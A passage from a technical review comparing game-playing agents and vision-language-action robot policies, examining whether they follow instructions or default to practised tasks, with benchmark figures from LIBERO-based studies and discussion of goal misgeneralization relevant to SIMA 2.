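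ByteDance also trained a version on the instruction data alone. It was worse overall but slightly better at talking to characters. People often run past characters in the 1,731 hours of ordinary play, and the agent trained on that play had learned to do the same.

Poor instruction following remained the second most common cause of failure, after problems with seeing and understanding the scene. An agent told to pick up the flower on the left sometimes turned away to look for something else, and one told to defeat three slimes might leave after defeating two. *Lumine* sorts failures by cause, which makes it more informative about instruction following than SIMA 1's pass rates. However, human evaluators assigned both the scores and the causes, and each task had only five runs.

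### Five hundred games and the W key

*Game-TARS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training on hundreds of games with different rules does not weaken the strong habits an agent can form from one game. The paper describes training on more than 20,000 hours of play, along with programming, web research and ordinary desktop tasks. The agent uses a mouse and keyboard in every game, so all the recordings share one format.

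After the main training, the model would press the space bar to jump even when the prompt assigned jumping to the up arrow. It also tended to press W, the usual key for walking forward, whatever the situation. It had learned from playing many games which keys players press most often overall.

Wang and colleagues responded by changing the keys at random. For example, they might replace every W in a recording with X and state in the prompt that X means "move forward". The agent can then predict the right key only by using the prompt or working the key out from earlier actions. The swapped-keys test that would suit SIMA 2 is similar, but Wang and colleagues swap keys for training. This mainly teaches the agent how to act rather than what to aim for, so an agent could learn that X moves it forward and still walk to the wrong house.

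More than 90% of the recorded actions repeat the one before, so a model can predict most of them by copying the previous action. As a second change, the team halved the loss weight of each further repeat. The table shows the results.

| | Ordinary loss | Repeats count less |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all recorded actions | 59% | 47% |
| Accuracy when the action changes | 12% | 39% |
| Success in Minecraft combat tasks | 14.5% | 22.2% |

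The agent that predicted players' actions less accurately played better. As in the T-shaped maze, a few decisions matter more than all the steps between them.

Game-TARS did well in games that were new to it. In two of four browser games, it beat the best of at least four human newcomers. It also generally outscored GPT-5 and other general models of the time in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. The browser comparison somewhat favors the agent, since it uses the agent's best score from at least five runs and the games paused while it computed. As with Lumine's missions, the aim is also fairly obvious from the game itself, such as driving forward in a race.

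Wang and colleagues also found that adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding images, text and non-game tasks raised it to 72%. The first increase is a factor of 1.55, close to the factor of 1.67 by which SIMA 1 beat its specialists.

This comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because the larger dataset had more games and more data. Minecraft was also in Game-TARS's training data throughout, so the result shows that training on other games helps with a game the model has also trained on. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a robotics paper, tests variety more cleanly by comparing datasets of equal duration with different ranges of tasks and scenes. It finds that adding variety along with hours helps more than adding hours alone.

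### A thousand games and no stated goal

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) has the most varied training data of the three. The team collected 40,000 hours of internet videos in which players displayed their game controller in a corner of the screen. Software read the button presses from that display, and the team then covered it so that the model couldn't copy the presses from it.

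NitroGen adapts its network from GR00T N1, a robot model that follows instructions, but removes the part that processes language. The model takes a single frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions. In the notation used for SIMA, it learns π(A|O), with no G. It has no input for an instruction, so its language conditionality is exactly zero.

Even without instructions or training for any particular game, NitroGen had some success in fights, platforming and exploration across 30 tasks in ten games. It did about as well in newly generated levels as in fixed ones it might have memorised. Magne and colleagues chose tasks in which the opening picture was enough to prompt the right behaviour, such as a boss fight, where the obvious action for a character holding a sword is to attack.

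In these scenes, as with a carrot beside a cutting board, the setting suggests the task, so an agent that takes no instructions can still act sensibly. If someone captioned a clip of NitroGen winning a boss fight "defeat the boss", the agent would appear to be following an instruction. If training on a variety of games is enough to produce this behavior, then a SIMA agent's competence across many games isn't evidence that it follows its user's instructions.

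To test transfer, the team left one game out of training, then trained the model further on that game and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch. The earlier training raised success by an average of 10% in a game seen from above and 25% in a 3D action game, both in relative terms. With 30 hours of data from the action game, combat improved by 52%, navigation by 25%, and tasks specific to that game by only 5%.

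SIMA 1's zero-shot agents had the same strengths and weaknesses, but NitroGen had trained on the new game before the test. Its result shows that training on a thousand games helps an agent learn a new one, but gives little evidence of how well the agent would play a new game without training on it first.

### When another kind of game makes things worse

*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing which games help. A coding agent wrote 41 small games in Roblox, a platform for user-made games, and a scripted player for each one. The scripted players could read the game's internal state but acted through the keyboard and mouse. Their successful attempts, together with scripted play in Minecraft, made up just 150 hours of training data.

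Many of the tasks come in pairs, so the agent regularly sees the same scene with two different instructions, such as to shoot all the red targets or all the blue ones. A game enters the training set only if a scripted player that pursues the wrong target rarely passes.

The resulting agent, SCRIPT2PLAY, averaged 0.64 out of 1 in five test games made with a different engine. The best general model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 0.473, and NitroGen averaged 0.064. The published experiments don't include an agent trained without the paired tasks, so they don't show how much those tasks contributed to the result. NitroGen was at a disadvantage in games that come with instructions, but it did poorly even on the obstacle course, where the way forward is fairly clear.

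Liu and colleagues then trained agents on different kinds of Roblox game and tested each agent ten times in three of the new games.

| Kinds of game in training | Shooting game | Obstacle course | Survival game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Dodging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Combat, dodging and running courses | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
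| None (random actions) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Agents did well only when they had trained on the matching kind of game. Adding combat games to dodging games in training did no harm, but adding running courses as well cut the survival score almost in half. The agents had learned from the running courses to move forward by default, which made them fall off sooner in the survival game.

In the same study, a version trained only on 27 hours of Minecraft did not transfer as Lumine did. It averaged 0.028 in the five new games, hardly better than random play, and scored zero in the shooting game. The combat agent in the table trained on 20.5 hours, so a shortage of hours can't fully explain the low scores. The Minecraft version also used an older base model, which may have contributed. Training on one game seems to transfer when the new game requires the same skills, and Lumine's best result came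 in the game most like the one it trained on.

### Which comparisons are fair

| Agent | Games in training | Role of language | Test in new games | Scoring there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | about ten environments | an instruction for each short task | short tasks, zero-shot | programs and human judges |
| SIMA 2 | ten environments | instructions, dialogue and reasoning | short tasks, zero-shot | programs |
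| Lumine | one | one fixed instruction, then its own reasoning | story missions, zero-shot | time to finish |
| Game-TARS | about 500 | a prompt with the rules and controls | browser games, a shooter and a simulator, zero-shot | the games' own scores |
| NitroGen | over 1,000 | none | tasks after further training in the game | human judges |

Success in new games isn't a fair basis for ranking the agents. Star Rail guides the player, unlike Minecraft, so Lumine's seven hours in Star Rail aren't necessarily a greater achievement than SIMA 2 collecting coal in Minecraft, even though they sound far more impressive. SIMA 2 also had to follow a different instruction each time.

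Comparisons within one laboratory are more reliable because much more stays the same. Comparing NitroGen with a network trained from scratch is a fair test of whether pretraining helps, and comparing SIMA 1 with specialists trained on one game each is a fair test of whether training on other games helps. The two experiments agree on what transfers, and this agreement is more informative than any ranking because they used different games, data and networks.

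Each laboratory tested its own agent, so none of the results in the table is independent. However, Lumine's finishing times and Game-TARS's scores depend little on a judge's opinion, because the game's rules determine when a mission is complete. NVIDIA released NitroGen's weights, so others can run it on tests its developers didn't choose.

General models have become strong competitors. On a set of Minecraft tasks with instructions, Liu and colleagues report scores of 69.6% for SCRIPT2PLAY, 64.5% for Game-TARS and 82.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, which had no special training for the test. Future comparisons between training on one game and training on many should therefore include an agent with no game training.

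Lumine and Game-TARS both come from ByteDance and use the same controls, so the company could answer much of the question by testing Game-TARS in Wuthering Waves and Lumine in the browser games.

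## Robot policies that do the usual task whatever they are told

SIMA's reports give the share of attempts that failed, but not in how many of those the agent completed a different task. Robotics researchers began counting such cases in late 2025, in robots that run on vision-language-action models, the same kind of model as SIMA 2. Some of the highest-scoring models usually carry out the task they practised in a scene, even when the instruction asks for another.

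### A benchmark where the scene gives the task away

Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm does things like put a bowl on a stove. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it for research on lifelong learning, to see whether a robot that keeps learning new tasks can draw on the old ones. It has since become the standard benchmark for vision-language-action models. Developers train a model on demonstrations of 40 tasks and then test it on the same 40. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that only the objects' starting positions differ between training and testing, and by too little for a person to notice.

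LIBERO's tasks come in four suites of ten. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene has one task, so a robot can tell the task from the scene alone. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share the same scene. These are real versions of the two made-up cases from earlier, the ten kitchens with one task each and the single kitchen with ten. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained with instructions to one trained without them.

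| Suite | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

A robot that picked one of the Goal suite's ten tasks at random would score about 10%. The instruction hardly matters in the other suites, so only a quarter of the benchmark tests whether a robot uses its instruction.

*APT* (2026) derives the same limit on the value of language that applied to SIMA's cloning. It adds that a policy is simpler if it ignores language, so training tends towards such a policy when its loss is nearly as low as that of one that uses language.

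### Blank, garbled and reworded instructions

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open model trained on the Open X-Embodiment recordings, and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. In one example, they replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with random letters, and the robot still reached for the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm took the soup.

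These are single examples, so they don't show how often this happens. The soup example is also weak evidence that the policy chose wrongly, because there was no salad dressing on the table.

Moving the objects was enough to cause the headline result of *LIBERO-PRO*, a fall from over 90% success to 0%, so that result is only partly about ignoring instructions. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, because the arm still reached for the old spot. A robot with that problem would fail whatever the instruction was, so it is missing a skill. π0.5 did somewhat better, succeeding 38% of the time in the Goal suite with moved objects.

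*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including OpenVLA, several of its descendants and π0, under seven kinds of disturbance. Rewording the instructions lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 62 for moving the camera. Some of the rewordings were quite hard, such as one that called a plate a flat surface for holding food.

A robot policy may still succeed when its instruction is reworded because it understands language well, or because it ignores the instruction. Fei and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a newer fine-tuning method, did about as well in the Object suite as it had with the instruction. When they changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots mostly fetched the original object. In one case, the instruction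 asked for butter and the arm picked up the alphabet soup.

Fei and colleagues found that blank instructions greatly reduced success only in the Long suite, and suggest that longer tasks need more guidance. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports nearly the reverse for OpenVLA-OFT, with 85.0% success in Long and 10.0% in Goal. The second result is easier to believe, since no robot can reliably pick the right one of ten tasks without an instruction. The rewording test in *LIBERO-Plus* also supports it, as OpenVLA-OFT completed 87.0% of the reworded Long tasks but only 53.2% of the Goal ones.

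Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 91.2% with reworded instructions. But the reworded instructions still describe tasks the robot practised, so in three of the four suites a robot could score well on them without using language.

### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

*When Vision Overrides Language* introduces 50 new tasks for LIBERO's scenes, all physically possible, and runs each one 50 times. It measures how often the robot completes the requested task and how often it completes the one it had practised in that scene.

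| Model | Success on the original tasks | New instruction: did the requested task | New instruction: did the practised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A model can score 97% on the standard test and still almost never do a different task when asked. But some of the new tasks involved objects that the robots hadn't handled during fine-tuning, so a robot may fail at those because it lacks the skill.

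To check this, the researchers removed the practised task's object from the Spatial scenes and kept the new instructions. Average success doubled, from 20% to 40%. An emptier table may be slightly easier to work on, but the robots also touched the requested object much more often (64% of the time instead of 39%). They evidently had the skill to succeed in many of the attempts they had failed. This meets the condition for goal misgeneralization that the agent could have done what its designers intended.

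When π0 received a different valid instruction, it still did the original task 45% of the time. With no instruction, it completed only 18.5% of the original tasks, so testing it only with blank instructions would have given the wrong impression that it depends heavily on language.

How developers fine-tune a model also matters a great deal. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a similar test in the Object suite, where OpenVLA-OFT still did the practised task in 96.0% of attempts and the original OpenVLA did it in only 2.0%. The wrong instruction stopped the original OpenVLA from doing the old task, but the 2.0% figure doesn't show that the robot did the new one.

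Even in the Goal suite, where the robots clearly use language, they may not understand the request. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that a new instruction there often made the robot perform one of the other tasks it had practised. In 34 of 45 cases, the researchers could predict which one from the model's internal representation. Because the instruction selected among practised tasks, the robot could change its behaviour without doing what the user wanted, and a test that only checked for a change would overestimate how well it followed instructions.

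*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the model Being-H0.5 always went for the top object when told to, but also often went for it when told to take the bottom one.

The failure also occurs on real robots, but more often in some tasks than in others. *When Vision Overrides Language* trained π0.5 on 20 recordings of an arm picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one recording each for the left and right cups. The model went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 attempts when told to take the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to take the right one. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, and training similarly weighted toward Coke, it went for the Coke in only 1 of 20 attempts when told to take one of the others. The model seems to have been much better at telling drinks apart than at telling left from right.

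Another robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the robot often added the banana too. SIMA 2's stricter tests would catch some such errors, because they limit what the agent may do after finishing the task.

### Guidance helps, but mostly by stopping the wrong task

The same researchers tried guidance, which SIMA 1 also uses. For π0.5, they applied it directly to the arm's movements, at a strength equivalent to λ = 0.5 in SIMA's formula. The better of their two versions used a second network, trained without language, to predict the movement without an instruction.

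With this version, π0.5 completed the requested task in 21.7% of attempts, up from 13.2%, and the practised task in 36.2%, down from 60.9%. Most of the roughly 25-point drop in the practised task was matched by a rise in attempts where the robot completed neither task, since completion of the requested task rose by less than 9 points. That may still be an improvement for a user who would rather the robot fail than put the wrong thing in the basket. OpenVLA-OFT, which had almost completely ignored its instructions, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1% on the requested task.

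Blanking out some instructions during training, as STEVE-1's developers did, avoids the need to train a second network, but it backfired when the researchers tried it with π0.5. On the new Spatial tasks, success fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance, and the robot did the practised task 86.5% of the time. If the scene already reveals the task, examples with blank instructions train the model to act without them. STEVE-1 learned from much more varied play, which may be why blanking worked there.

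Guidance also raised the delay for each batch of 15 movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds. *CofactVLA* (2026) proposes computing the instruction-free prediction in the same pass through the network.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) raises a more basic objection. An instruction can direct the model to an object in the picture, or it can directly trigger a memorised movement. Ordinary guidance strengthens both effects, so it may strengthen the wrong habit if the instruction triggers one. The paper's method tries to separate the two effects and amplify only the first.

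### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

Lian and colleagues instead changed the training to reward actions that make the instruction easier to guess than it would be from the picture alone.

One method adds 64 learned tokens to the model to summarise the information the action network needs. Training uses two orders, one with the tokens before the instruction, so that they can draw only on the picture, and one with the tokens after it, so that they can draw on both. An extra training term rewards the model for making the instruction easier to predict. The robot needs only the second order during use, so the method doesn't slow it down.

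On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, success rose from 55.2% to 57.5% with the tokens alone and to 66.5% with the full method. On a real robot that had practised with four vegetables in the same scene, success rose from 59% to 81%. The vegetable test is more relevant here because the robot had to choose the right vegetable, but the published scores don't separate picking the wrong vegetable from dropping the right one.

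The explanation is also less certain than the results. The additional term uses the tokens that come before the instruction, and tokens based only on the picture can't contain information about the instruction that isn't already in the picture. Some of the gain may therefore come from something else, such as extra practice at predicting language. Lian and colleagues found that their model could still hold a conversation after training, while the ordinary version produced gibberish.

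*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) takes the opposite approach and penalises visual features that reveal the task. This could make the model rely more on the instruction, but the penalty needs some care, because a robot told to cut a carrot also needs to see it.

### Two more recordings

Lian and colleagues call collecting ambiguous scenes the long-term, fundamental solution. *When Vision Overrides Language* suggests that a few recordings might be enough. The researchers used two real scenes, each with 20 recordings of one usual task, and added zero, one or two recordings of each of two alternative tasks. They asked for the alternatives 40 times in all. The second column shows H(G|O), the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene, calculated from the number of recordings.

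| Recordings of each alternative | Uncertainty about the instruction | Successes in 40 attempts | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.82 bits | 22 | 30 |

This is a large gain from eight additional recordings, and guidance increased it further. Some of the gain came from new movements the robot learned from the recordings, not from better use of the instruction. Without guidance, success rose only from 0 to 6 in 20 when the robot had to take the left or right cup instead of an identical middle one, which requires little new skill. It rose from 3 to 16 when the robot had to put a cup on a plate or into a basket.

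Glossop and colleagues, who added alternative endings to recordings of a driving robot, also tested their method on a robot arm. When other objects on the table made several tasks plausible, the ordinary model often wavered between them. The model trained with the additional instructions succeeded twice as often.

### What carries over to SIMA

The percentages for these robot models don't carry over to SIMA 2. Most of the models had broad pretraining, but their developers then tuned them on a few dozen tasks, which gave them little or no practice at following the new instructions in the scenes where they were tested. SIMA 2's last stages of training covered ten environments, with many instructions in each. SIMA 2 also kept most of Gemini's abilities, while the ordinary model in *LangForce* could no longer converse.

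SIMA's instructions are probably more varied as well. According to *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026), fewer than 2% of the instructions in several widely used robot datasets are unique. DeepMind's setter-solver recordings from 2020 had about one distinct instruction for every two episodes.

Whether broad training removes default behaviour depends partly on the kind of variety it adds. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 recordings with new camera angles, lighting, backgrounds and wordings. The recordings were made by replaying the original movements in altered scenes, so no scene gained a second task. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with reworded instructions in the Goal suite rose only from 47.6% to 55.1%.

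The closest robot comparison to SIMA is a model trained broadly and not tuned for the test. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model from Physical Intelligence, trained on many robots, homes and tasks. In its training recordings of table clearing, rubbish always went in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the researchers asked for the reverse. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when they had only collected recordings of the opposite direction. The company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, struggled with both requests, and π0.7 did much better.

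This is encouraging for SIMA because it shows that a broadly trained model can act against a strong habit. But the earlier models had varied training too, so narrow tuning isn't the only cause of the problem. For the microwave task, π0.7 also needed a second model, which turned the instruction into a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. That model was trained on web images and videos as well as robot data. A robot is less likely to fall back on habit when it is given a picture of food in the fridge than when it is given a sentence.

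Ai and colleagues also trained one model without the fifth of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first did clearly worse at new tasks, which is good evidence that task variety helps with new skills. They didn't compare the two models on the reversed tasks, so this doesn't show whether variety also helped the robot overcome its habits.

The robot results apply most directly to SIMA 2's first ASKA experiment where, as in LIBERO, the agent practised and was scored on the same small set of tasks.

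DeepMind could look for such failures without recording new play. It could run its automatic success checks for other tasks on SIMA 2's failed attempts and count how often the agent completed a task nobody had asked for.
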